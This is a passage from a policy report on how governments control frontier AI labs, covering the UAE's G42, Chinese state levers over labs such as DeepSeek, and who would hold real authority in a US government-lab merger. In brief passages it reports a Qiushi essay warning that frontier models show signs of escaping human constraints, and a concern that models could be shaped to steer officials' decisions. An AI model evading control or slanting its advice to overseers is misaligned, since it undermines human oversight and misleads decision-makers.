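World Liberty confirmed the original investment to Weiss but called any link to the administration's chip decisions "100% false". The White House says there is no conflict of interest because a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets. Trump has said he did not know about the deal when it was signed, according to The Defiant. *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he defended keeping a stake in the company, saying that he knew little about it and could not tell his sons to stop running it. Later that month the company and the White House repeated their denials after a Democratic lawmaker raised new questions about the timing.

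No public evidence shows that Abu Dhabi got the chips because of the investment, and Washington had other reasons to reward it. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) points to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The rule credits the country with a "key role" in the war that began in February and values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. But the denials do not remove the conflict of interest, because a trust run by Trump's children still lets his family profit from a company whose other large investor wants favourable decisions from his government.

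Members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had discussed export rules for the UAE with World Liberty or the Trump family. They wrote that the department's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, had denied having such conversations himself but had not said whether Lutnick had (Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

### A merger without an opposition

G42 meets the decision-rights test for its own models. A senior official controls its leadership and can approve or stop its projects. The government can use its systems through agencies that answer to the same family, and G42 cannot end that relationship by leaving a contract. However, the test was designed for a lab and a state that start out separate. G42 and the state have shared a leader from the beginning, so it makes little sense to ask whether officials or company executives are in charge.

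Tahnoon can decide as national security adviser what the state needs, and then supply it as G42's chairman. The country's institutions give nobody else a strong way to object. The Federal National Council, the UAE's nearest equivalent to a parliament, can debate laws and recommend changes but cannot block legislation. The rulers of the emirates appoint half of its 40 members, and voters selected by the rulers elect the rest. The president appoints the judges of the highest federal court with the approval of the other rulers. The UAE does not allow political parties.

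Microsoft and Silver Lake can argue in board meetings, sell their shares or, in Microsoft's case, threaten to withdraw technology, but they can't outvote a controlling shareholder. G42's employees can resign, but the UAE's other well-known AI models, the Falcon series, come from a government research institute. A researcher who objected to working for the state would probably have to leave the country.

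Tahnoon's brother, as president and ruler, can dismiss him or move responsibility for AI to someone else, and relatives may compete for influence. This restrains Tahnoon, but it does little for residents who object to how the family as a whole uses AI.

### How far American technology limits Abu Dhabi

American companies supply the best chips and the best models that Abu Dhabi uses. On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman met the crown prince as officials signed four agreements with OpenAI. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a pilot in which OpenAI's models check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports. Officials make the final decisions. Mubadala is to use the models to analyse investments, and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, signed a five-year agreement to bring the models to government,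 businesses and schools.

The permit system runs on chips inside the UAE, which protects it from some interruptions but not from an American order. A Commerce Department letter like the one that took Fable 5 offline could cut Abu Dhabi's government off from OpenAI's models within hours.

Abu Dhabi could then run Chinese open-weight models on the same machines. These are some months behind the best American models, but they would probably be good enough to check food-import permits. Chips are harder to replace. Those already in the data centres would keep working but slowly fall behind newer ones. Huawei could not easily supply chips as good in the quantities that a 5-gigawatt campus needs. Turning to Chinese models might also lead Washington to stop the next shipment of chips.

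G42 has already given up Huawei equipment and Chinese investments to keep its access to the American technology it depends on. It is uncertain how complete this break with China was. The House Democrats wrote that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its cooperation with China on AI and other technology.

However, American conditions mainly protect American interests. They are meant to keep chips away from China and other adversaries, and they cover the ruling family's use of AI to watch people at home much less. The July rule even gives Emirati government agencies easier access to some goods that the United States controls because police forces could misuse them. OpenAI could refuse to help with surveillance, but it would risk its business with a government that also invests in it through MGX.

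### What does not carry over to the United States

G42 shows what a completed merger can look like. It offers little evidence about how a government would take over a successful private lab, because Abu Dhabi's ruling family never had to overcome a lab's resistance. Money was not much of an obstacle for the family either. Buying 51% of both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $927 billion at their 2026 valuations. The fund that Tahnoon runs is worth more than that, while an American president would have to ask Congress for the money.

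An American official also could not easily hold a position like Tahnoon's. A federal criminal law bars most executive-branch officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, unless they have a waiver. A national security adviser who owned and chaired OpenAI would need a waiver to lawfully set policy on frontier AI. The law does not cover the president, so the World Liberty investment could be legal under it even if it influenced a decision on chips.

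Americans can also oppose such decisions openly, with mixed results. Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon, and an Intel shareholder is challenging the government's stake in that company. In February 2026 Warren introduced a Senate resolution calling for the UAE chip sales to be reversed (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor*, 2026). Democrats also wanted hearings on World Liberty, but only the Republican committee chairs could schedule them. Congress can therefore be a weak check when the president's party controls it, though an election can change that.

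A merged American project could be less restrained than G42 in one respect. Washington can threaten Abu Dhabi's supply of chips and models, but no foreign government has comparable power over the United States. Even Taiwan, which makes chips the labs need, relies on American military support and could hardly risk cutting them off. Any effective limits on an American project would have to come from inside the country.

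## How the Chinese state directs private AI labs

Chinese officials decide which models the country's private AI companies may launch, and sometimes whether their best researchers may go abroad. But Beijing cannot direct the best-known AI start-ups as their chairman, the way Sheikh Tahnoon directs G42. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of company filings, traced 81.6% of DeepSeek's main Chinese company to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and 51.8% of Moonshot AI's to Yang Zhilin. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which also build frontier models, are private companies too.

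### Registration before release

Since 2023, companies have had to register most public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This gives Chinese officials a standing power over releases that American officials lacked in 2026. Chinese officials have used it mainly to control political content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they were still paying much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to AI systems escaping human control. The labs also have some influence over the rules. Regulators softened their 2023 proposals under pressure from industry, according to War on the Rocks.

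In October 2026 an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Days earlier, two ministries had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that open-source releases would get licences automatically. An automatic licence places little burden on a lab, but once the system exists, officials could start to refuse some applications, which they would have to do before a lab published its weights.

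### Party organizations and 1% stakes

The Communist Party expects private companies to have party organizations, which can pass officials' wishes directly to managers. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* describes how industry alliances help bring party officials and committees into the governance of private firms. One alliance in Guangzhou arranged several agreements to do this between its private and state-owned members.

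There is little public evidence of what party organizations do inside frontier labs. WireScreen examined 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that seven were party members. Only one of the seven was a chief executive, and the other six were officials and laboratory directors.

The state can also buy a tiny stake with special rights. In April 2021 three state entities bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. The entities got no shares in the holding company that owned TikTok. A CAC fund later bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which then appointed a new director. People involved said the aim was to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser, according to the NZ Herald.

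The law scholar Angela Zhang told Global Finance, in *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, that golden shares had let the Chinese government appoint directors, veto important decisions and intervene more directly in content. They work much like the US government's golden share in US Steel.

In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, commercial investors, including Tencent, had to give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless the company listed earlier. The only exception was a national AI fund, which got 0.28% of the company with voting rights. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, can easily outvote the fund, but the exception suggests that he did not dictate terms to the state as he did to Tencent.

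### State investors

State investors provided about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) DeepSeek raised in its second funding round, up from 2% of the first, according to 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the second-round investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership. If the state's share of the partnership matches its share of the money, it gained about 4.7% of DeepSeek. Liang would still have about two thirds of the company, assuming he sold no shares.

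State holdings can be hard to see. Moonshot's shareholder register lists no government bodies, but WireScreen traced the investment funds on it to their owners and found 18 government bodies, which together held 18.1%. The largest holder was the national pension fund, with 7.4%. Others included Shenzhen's finance bureau and the city government of Yangzhou. These bodies have different aims, and adding up their stakes overstates any one official's control.

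In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) also found that the state invests in AI companies without acting as their controlling shareholder. They consider its approach more collaborative and less top-down than it is usually portrayed.

### Chips and customers

US export controls make advanced chips scarce in China, so anyone who can supply them has leverage over a lab. While DeepSeek was raising its second funding round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries. Chinese officials also restrict supply. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

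The state is also building its own computing capacity. The Cairo Review describes plans for the government to buy and lease computing power, for a national system to monitor and allocate it, and for large state-owned companies to invest more. If a lab depended on this capacity, officials could delay its next training run by giving the chips to someone else. Alibaba and Tencent are less exposed because they have large clouds of their own.

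State-owned companies can also be important customers. In February 2025 all three state telecoms operators added DeepSeek's models to their cloud services. Two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, later invested in the company. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so state companies can run its models without paying it and have less business to threaten to withdraw. That threat would be stronger against a lab that sells custom systems to state banks.

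### Control over researchers

China's travel restrictions on staff at private AI firms began at DeepSeek early in 2026. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that top researchers had to surrender their passports to their employers. By May the restrictions covered other firms such as Alibaba, and people whose AI work the government considered strategically important needed approval before going abroad (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)).

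In September officials told some executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) adds in *怕都跑去美國？* that this was not a blanket travel ban and might not apply to every restricted researcher's family. The same month, new rules allowed the authorities to stop citizens who endangered China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

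Chinese officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, an AI company founded in China, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the purchase, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

Chinese researchers under these restrictions can still resign, but unlike American researchers, they cannot easily take their knowledge abroad. The policy could backfire by giving ambitious young engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to restrict.

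### Why Beijing has not seized the labs

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to nationalize labs than Washington does because it already has many other ways to direct them. A takeover could also cause a lab to fall behind, even with privileged access to state chips, if its best engineers left or it spent its time answering to bureaucrats. The Review finds signs that officials understand this risk in Chinese policy documents, which, for example, emphasize better pay and easier movement between companies and research institutes.

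Beijing has also shown that it can discipline a company without owning it. After Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators, the government cancelled the $37 billion stock market listing of Alibaba's sister company, Ant Group, and fined Alibaba $2.75 billion. War on the Rocks describes this as a message that competition could produce winners, but Beijing would decide what happened to them.

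The travel restrictions weaken the Review's argument about talent. They suggest that officials will accept some harm to research in exchange for control, and they would make it harder for researchers to leave China after a takeover. But researchers who stay can still join another company or work less hard.

The Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
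- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War, a crisis over Taiwan or new sanctions threaten China's access to AI.
- American or allied labs pass a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on private firms whose interests differ from the state's.
- Labs escape control over their computing power by using foreign data centres, cloud services or ownership structures.

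The Review considers the fourth condition perhaps the most important. Even if it were met, the Review expects Beijing to try stricter licences, compulsory government access and direct orders before taking ownership. The government's response to offshore holding companies fits that prediction. Many Chinese start-ups have had one, usually in the Cayman Islands. Regulators put pressure on companies with this structure, and the start-up StepFun dismantled its own in April 2026, so the state achieved its aim without taking over the company.

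Chinese officials and party writers gave more attention to AI safety late in 2026. Xi Jinping had already warned in January that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). On 3 November, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could apply to training as well as release, which would give officials a say in decisions that model registration does not cover.

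The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not set policy, but a government that believed these warnings would have a new reason to supervise training closely, and perhaps to take over a lab after an accident.

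### Military-civil fusion and the evidence of military use

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian organisations and the armed forces. Some American analysts conclude that private labs are already arms of the state. Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes state institutions, elite labs and companies as "mobilized in concert", though much of this effort is meant to modernise industry. Lawfare argues that once Beijing considers a technology strategic, it pushes companies, banks and research institutes in the same direction.

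The National Intelligence Law of 2017 partly supports this view, since it requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese lab could hardly fight a military demand in court and in the press as Anthropic did. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026.

The Chinese military uses models from private Chinese labs. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen of the military's tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had also shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. But anyone can download these models, so the army or a contractor can install them without the developer's help, and military use does not prove that the developer works for the state. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had earlier built a tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's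 terms prohibited military use.

Direct help from a lab would be much better evidence. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. That November, Alibaba denied a White House allegation that it was helping the Chinese military. The US government published little evidence for either claim.

The Cairo Review says there is no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with American labs, which work openly for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because China keeps many military contracts secret and its journalists have little freedom to investigate them. A leading Chinese lab would probably have to comply with a military request, but it is much less clear how many requests they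 have received.

Chinese labs come closer than American ones to meeting the decision-rights test for a merger. Officials have a binding say over public releases, and a lab cannot escape their authority by ending a contract. The test is harder to apply to control of the models. The state can copy an open model and use it as it likes, but so can everyone else. If labs had to give the state their best models and keep them from the public, the state would have a power that nobody else had, and there would be a strong case for calling this a merger.

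### How each government pushes the other towards control

American and Chinese officials can each mistake the other government's control over its labs for preparation for war. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington would not let a lab's values override national security. American analysts often consider Chinese labs effectively nationalized. If either government responds by tightening control over its own labs, it gives the other more evidence for its suspicions.

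DeepSeek's finances show how US export controls might push a private lab toward state money. The company at first avoided outside investors and state money to protect its global ambitions. Export controls then helped make chips expensive in China, and DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partly because of rising chip prices. State investors supplied more than a quarter of the money. American officials can now cite those investors as a reason for stricter controls, which would make chips even more expensive. DeepSeek might have taken the state's money anyway, since it also wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst.

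Rivalry with the United States explains only part of Beijing's control over private AI labs. The Chinese state began taking special stakes in private media companies in 2015, long before the race to build frontier models, because it wanted to control what people read and watched. Zhang (2026), in *China US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, cautions that the two governments have very different strategies even though both are interested in owning shares of AI companies. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would probably not end model registration or party influence, though they might make travel restrictions and export controls easier to relax.

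The Cairo Review proposes that the United States and China make narrow agreements to report incidents, notify each other before risky releases and communicate in a crisis. A Chinese official who gets advance notice of a powerful American model has less reason to assume it is a secret weapon. But Washington fears such talks would give away technology, and Beijing fears American safety rules are a way to hold China back. Washington's secret tests of frontier models make those fears harder to ease, because Beijing cannot tell whether American officials are looking for dangers or for weapons.

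## Whether officials or lab leaders would control a merged project

A government that takes decision rights from a lab needs expertise to use them well, and the people who know most about the models work for the lab. Officials could be legally in charge of a merged project while its engineers made most of the important decisions.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes this as a gap between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors, but the directors often follow the chief executive, who may approve whatever division heads propose.

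### What officials need to know to stop a training run

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose one project from several, and neither knows at first which ones are good. Both try to find out. If the boss succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. In that case he makes the decision, although she has the right to reject it.

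Suppose officials are the boss and the lab is the subordinate. If officials learn what they need to know with probability E, and the lab does with probability e, then officials have real authority with probability E and the lab has it with probability (1 − E) × e. With made-up values of 20% for E and 90% for e, the lab makes the real decision 72% of the time, officials make it 20% of the time, and nobody knows enough to go ahead in the other 8%. If better testing raised E to 60% and e stayed the same, the lab's share would fall to 36%.

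How much officials lose by approving the lab's favourite project depends on how well the lab's aims match theirs. They lose little if it gives them 90% of the benefit of their own favourite, but a lot if it gives them only 20%. Close supervision has a drawback too, because a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects.

The forecast in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* counted a project as government-led if officials had formal authority over training and acquired the finished model. A project could meet both conditions even if the lab made nearly all the decisions about training.

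The right to stop a run partway through gives officials less control than the right to approve it beforehand. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who lets work begin without her approval and would lose a lot by stopping it later. She steps in only when she expects the work to do more harm than that loss. If halting a run would waste $1 billion of computing time, officials who expected the run to do $500 million of harm would let it continue, even though they would have refused permission at the start.

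However, the model assumes that the lab's favourite project is better for officials than no project. If officials think an AI system might cause a disaster, their lack of knowledge about it is a reason to refuse it. Poorly informed officials can block a lab's work much more easily than they can direct it. The Commerce Department did not need a deep understanding of Fable 5 to force it offline in June 2026, but Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic had built a new classifier.

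A merger might even reduce what officials learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ from the boss's may hide information that the boss could use to overrule him. An independent agent does not face that risk. A private lab could tell officials about a dangerous capability and still decide for itself whether to release the AI model, while in a merged project the same report might lead officials to end the training run. Aghion and Tirole caution that their result for independent agents might not hold in a more complicated model. Officials could also require reports by law, but it is hard to demand a report on a capability that nobody outside the lab suspects.

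### How far the US government lags behind

The US government would start with a serious shortage of technical staff. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) found that private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that the gap was growing. She blames scarce talent, slow procurement, old computer systems and the incentives of officials, who take a risk when they try something new and get little reward if it works.

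The same delay can leave an agency further behind when AI improves faster. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every six months, an agency one year behind would be using systems that could handle tasks a quarter as long as the best systems could. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same delay would leave it with systems that could handle tasks only a sixteenth as long.

The government has adopted much more AI since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, especially for defence and intelligence. Even before then, the Pentagon accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the lag in adoption was worst in civilian agencies. Brookings argues that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for its first four months, may have made it harder for agencies to adopt AI, although one of its aims was to modernise federal technology.

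Officials can also use AI without being able to evaluate it. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its annual budget is less than the total value of some pay packages Meta has offered individual researchers. In April the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next director resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its test reports, and in November it still had no permanent leader.

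It was also becoming less clear whom the centre worked for. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had been reporting informally to the White House. Supporters hoped this would bring the centre more money and attention, while critics feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

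White House coordination on AI depended heavily on one person. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months, until staff changes left a gap. A lab can benefit from such a gap. Aghion and Tirole point out that although disagreement among several bosses can make a veto more likely, their subordinate may also be able to play them off against each other. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept working with the NSA while the Pentagon was trying to exclude it.

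A merger could narrow the technical gap between government and the labs, because government staff would see models being trained. Vaintrob allows that the gap might stop growing if the government took more direct control of AI development. But if officials began a merger in a crisis, they would have little time to hire and train staff before they had to make important decisions.

### The case for officials

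A government can deal effectively with open refusal, because it can send police into a data centre and courts can punish managers who defy a lawful order. These powers work badly against a researcher who keeps a good idea private or a team that takes twice as long as it needs to, since officials who cannot judge the work have trouble telling whether people are holding back or the work is hard.

Security clearances give officials more precise control, because they decide who may enter a classified project's building and read its results. A chief executive who lost a clearance could no longer follow the lab's most important work. But the leading labs employ many foreign citizens, and strict rules would exclude people the project needs. Officials would probably have to make exceptions, and they would depend on the lab to tell them who was indispensable.

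How much power government funding gives officials depends on what the merger lets the lab sell. A lab that keeps its commercial customers can survive a cut in government funding. If secrecy rules ended most of its public sales, the lab would need money from Congress to pay its staff and buy chips, and officials would have much more power over it.

The government can also get information about a lab from its competitors and suppliers. Officials heard about the flaw in Fable 5 from Amazon, which had run its own tests on the model. Such reports ease the problem Aghion and Tirole describe, because officials can learn what a lab's AI does without relying on the lab. But a competitor may exaggerate a rival's faults, so officials still need people who can check its claims.

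### The case for lab leaders

The lab's greatest advantage is its expertise, but officials do not need to match all of it, because checking a safety test takes far fewer people than training a frontier model. Vaintrob recommends higher pay for technical staff, faster hiring and security clearances, and emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. A few dozen very good people with full access might be enough to catch misleading claims, though they could not run the project if the lab's engineers left.

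Speed also favours the lab. If AI systems do a month's research in a few days, officials who need two weeks to study a proposal will be deciding about a project that has already changed. The project's rules can reduce this advantage by requiring work to stop until officials approve it, rather than letting it continue until they object. Delay would then hurt the lab instead of helping it, which would give the lab a good reason to explain its proposals quickly and clearly. But a rival country's progress could pressure officials to approve proposals they had not understood.

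A lab that holds the only copy of the weights can threaten to withdraw the model. A government copy on government computers would remove much of that threat. For example, Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's own systems. But the government would still need the lab for the next model, and officials would have to be able to retrain their copy to change how it behaved.

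Officials may also ask AI systems for advice about the project, including whether a new model is safe. Vaintrob warns that parts of the government could unknowingly rely on systems that their makers had shaped to advance an agenda. Officials could check the advice by having another company's model review the same evidence, but this safeguard would be weaker if all the labs had merged, because the same people might have trained both models.

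An official who hopes to work for a lab later may be reluctant to annoy it. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect a company while they are negotiating for a job there, but it cannot stop them from being lenient in the hope of a future offer. Hiring from the labs can help the government, since a former lab researcher knows which questions to ask, but that researcher may still have friends at the lab or own shares in it.

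### Why a merger of all the labs could weaken the state

Both sides would have something the other needed, so control would depend partly on what each could do without an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation between the state and a lab is worth 100. Without a deal, the lab gets 5, because the state can withhold contracts, permits and chips. The state gets 80 if it can turn to a rival lab that is nearly as good, but only 10 if there is no rival. With a deal, each side gets what it would have had without one, plus half of the extra value the deal creates.

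With a rival available, the deal creates 100 − 80 − 5 = 15 in extra value. The two sides split this equally, so the lab gets 5 + 7.5 = 12.5 and the state gets 80 + 7.5 = 87.5. Without a rival, the extra value is 100 − 10 − 5 = 85, so the lab gets 47.5 and the state gets 52.5.

| Situation | What the state gets without a deal | Lab's share of a deal | State's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival lab is available | 80 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
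| All labs have merged into one | 10 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| All have merged, and the state has the weights | 40 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| All have merged, and the state has the weights and the staff | 80 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

The state can therefore lose much of its bargaining power by merging all the labs, unless it also takes over the model weights and the staff. Taking the weights alone helps only partly, because they soon go out of date, and the government cannot easily make the staff stay.

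Officials might accept weaker control in return for a better project. If the combined labs could produce something worth 150 instead of 100, the state would get 77.5, which is still less than it got when it could choose between labs. The project would have to be worth more than 170 for the state to gain from the merger.

The state might also do better without a deal than the example assumes, because it would still have older models and could use open ones. Within a merged project, it could keep two competing teams. This would duplicate some expensive work, but officials could compare the teams' claims and give more chips to the team they trusted. The US government did something similar with nuclear weapons in 1952, when it set up the Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos.

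### Oppenheimer's clearance

The career of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led Los Alamos during the Second World War, shows that officials' control over an expert depends heavily on whether they can replace him. Army security officers did not want to clear him in 1943 because of his links with Communists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered them to clear him anyway, writing that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

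By 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the main scientific committee advising the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over nuclear weapons. The committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue. Other leading physicists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted to build it, so Truman could reject the committee's advice without losing all his experts.

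The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and voted 4–1 in June 1954 not to restore it. The Army had known about many of the associations that the commission held against him when Groves cleared him. He had left Los Alamos in 1945, and the weapons programme continued without him. He died in 1967, and in 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

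Oppenheimer's case is good evidence that the state can remove a famous scientist from a secret project once others can do the work. It is much weaker evidence about a conflict with a whole lab, because Oppenheimer did not own the laboratory and had no commercial customers or private investors to support him. He also could not have continued his weapons work at a competitor, as an AI researcher might.

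### Trump, Musk and SpaceX

In June 2025 the US government quarrelled with SpaceX, the only American company that could fly astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 so that it would have two ways to get them there, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Threatens to Decommission Dragon Amid Feud with Trump*. But Boeing's capsule had flown astronauts only once, and had worked so badly that they came home in a SpaceX Dragon. The only alternative to SpaceX was Russia's Soyuz.

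On 5 June, during an argument over a spending bill, Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon capsule "immediately", but he withdrew the threat a few hours later, according to the Associated Press's *Musk backs off threat to decommission Dragon space capsule* (2025).

The White House then told the Pentagon and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, which were worth about $22 billion. Sources told Reuters that the aim was to let Trump retaliate quickly if he chose to (*White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*). Futurism reported that the review also considered whether competitors could do the same work for less. Officials concluded that most of the contracts were too important to cut, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Semafor's *SpaceX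 keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025).

Trump had the formal authority to order the review and could have tried to cancel contracts, but he had no good substitute for SpaceX. *Trump-Musk showdown threatens US space plans* (Ahmed and Causit, 2025) quotes the space analyst Clayton Swope, who called a complete break "a doomsday scenario for both parties". SpaceX earned a lot from private customers, but losing its government work would have been a major blow.

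SpaceX's importance protected its contracts but did not give Musk control over policy. He wanted the Senate to reject the spending bill, but Trump signed it on 4 July. Ten days later the Pentagon announced its award to Musk's AI company, xAI. A lab inside a merged project might likewise be too useful to punish but still lose arguments over how the government used its models.

The government also tried to reduce its dependence. KMJ cites a Washington Post report that NASA and Pentagon officials urged Rocket Lab, Stoke Space and Blue Origin to develop alternatives faster, but Blue Origin's system for carrying crews to orbit was still years away, according to GeekWire. Swope also noted that military leaders tend to prefer owning the systems they depend on, and thought the quarrel might strengthen that preference. The Cairo Review similarly expects that if frontier models become central to military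 operations, the state will demand assured access and the right to override a lab.

AI is in some ways easier to replace than a crewed spacecraft. The leading labs were only months apart in capability in 2026, while a second capsule takes years to build and test. The government can also keep running a copy of an old model, whereas NASA could not have used a grounded Dragon. But if all the labs merged and no competitor remained, the government's dependence on the merged lab would be much closer to NASA's dependence on SpaceX in 2025.

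### How to tell who is in command

The project's legal documents would show who had formal authority, but an observer could learn who had real authority only from how people behaved when they disagreed.

| What to look at | Suggests that officials are in command | Suggests that lab leaders are in command |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes over training or release | Officials overrule the lab, and the decision lasts | Officials give way when the lab objects |
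| Safety tests | Government staff design and run their own | Officials rely on the lab's summaries |
| Late decisions | Work stops until officials answer | Work continues until officials object |
| Chips | Officials can move them to another team | The lab decides who gets them |
| Departures from the lab | The government can still run and retrain the model | The project stalls |
| Careers after a dispute | Lab executives lose their jobs or clearances | Officials who challenged the lab do |

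A long record of officials approving the lab's proposals would be hard to interpret. The officials might not understand what they were approving, or the lab might submit only proposals it knew they would accept. Proposals that the lab changed or dropped after talking to officials would be more informative about who was in control, but outsiders would rarely hear about them.

The 2026 release reviews showed signs of both government authority over the labs and government dependence on them. Commerce kept Fable 5 offline even though Anthropic disagreed about the danger, which is clear evidence that it could stop a release. But the government's evaluators had help from OpenAI's experts, and Anthropic promised them staff too. This help may have improved the tests, but it also made the evaluators more dependent on the companies they were checking.

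Secrecy makes most of these signs hard for the public to see. The White House has not published its framework for testing models (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether a lab may launch a model if the testers miss their deadline. Outsiders can still track the testing centre's budget, delayed launches, and where senior people go when they leave the government or a lab.

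## How merger changes the concentration of power

Whoever commanded a merged project, whether officials or lab leaders, would hold powers that a government and several rival companies now hold separately. That could make abuse easier, because fewer people would be able to notice it or refuse to take part. But a merger could also let officials stop a chief executive who would otherwise control very capable AI with little supervision.

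### Who holds power under each arrangement

| | Regulated private labs | Merger with several labs | Single merged project | Independent corporate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | The state | The state, using AI from several labs | The state, using AI from one project | The state, until the lab can defeat or evade it |
| Money | Investors and customers | Investors, customers and the state | The state and any investors it keeps | The lab |
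| Legitimacy | Elected officials make the rules | Elected officials share decisions with executives | Elected officials share decisions with the project's head | Only the rights of a private owner |
| Best AI | Several companies | Several labs and the government | One project | One company |
| Who can expose or resist abuse | Courts, Congress, rival labs, staff and customers | The same people, if secrecy rules allow it | Courts, Congress and the project's own staff | The state, rival labs and the lab's staff, while they still can |

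A merger could change control of the money as much as control of the models. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. If a merged project could draw on private money, Congress would lose one of its main ways to stop it, which is refusing to fund it.

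### How a single project concentrates power

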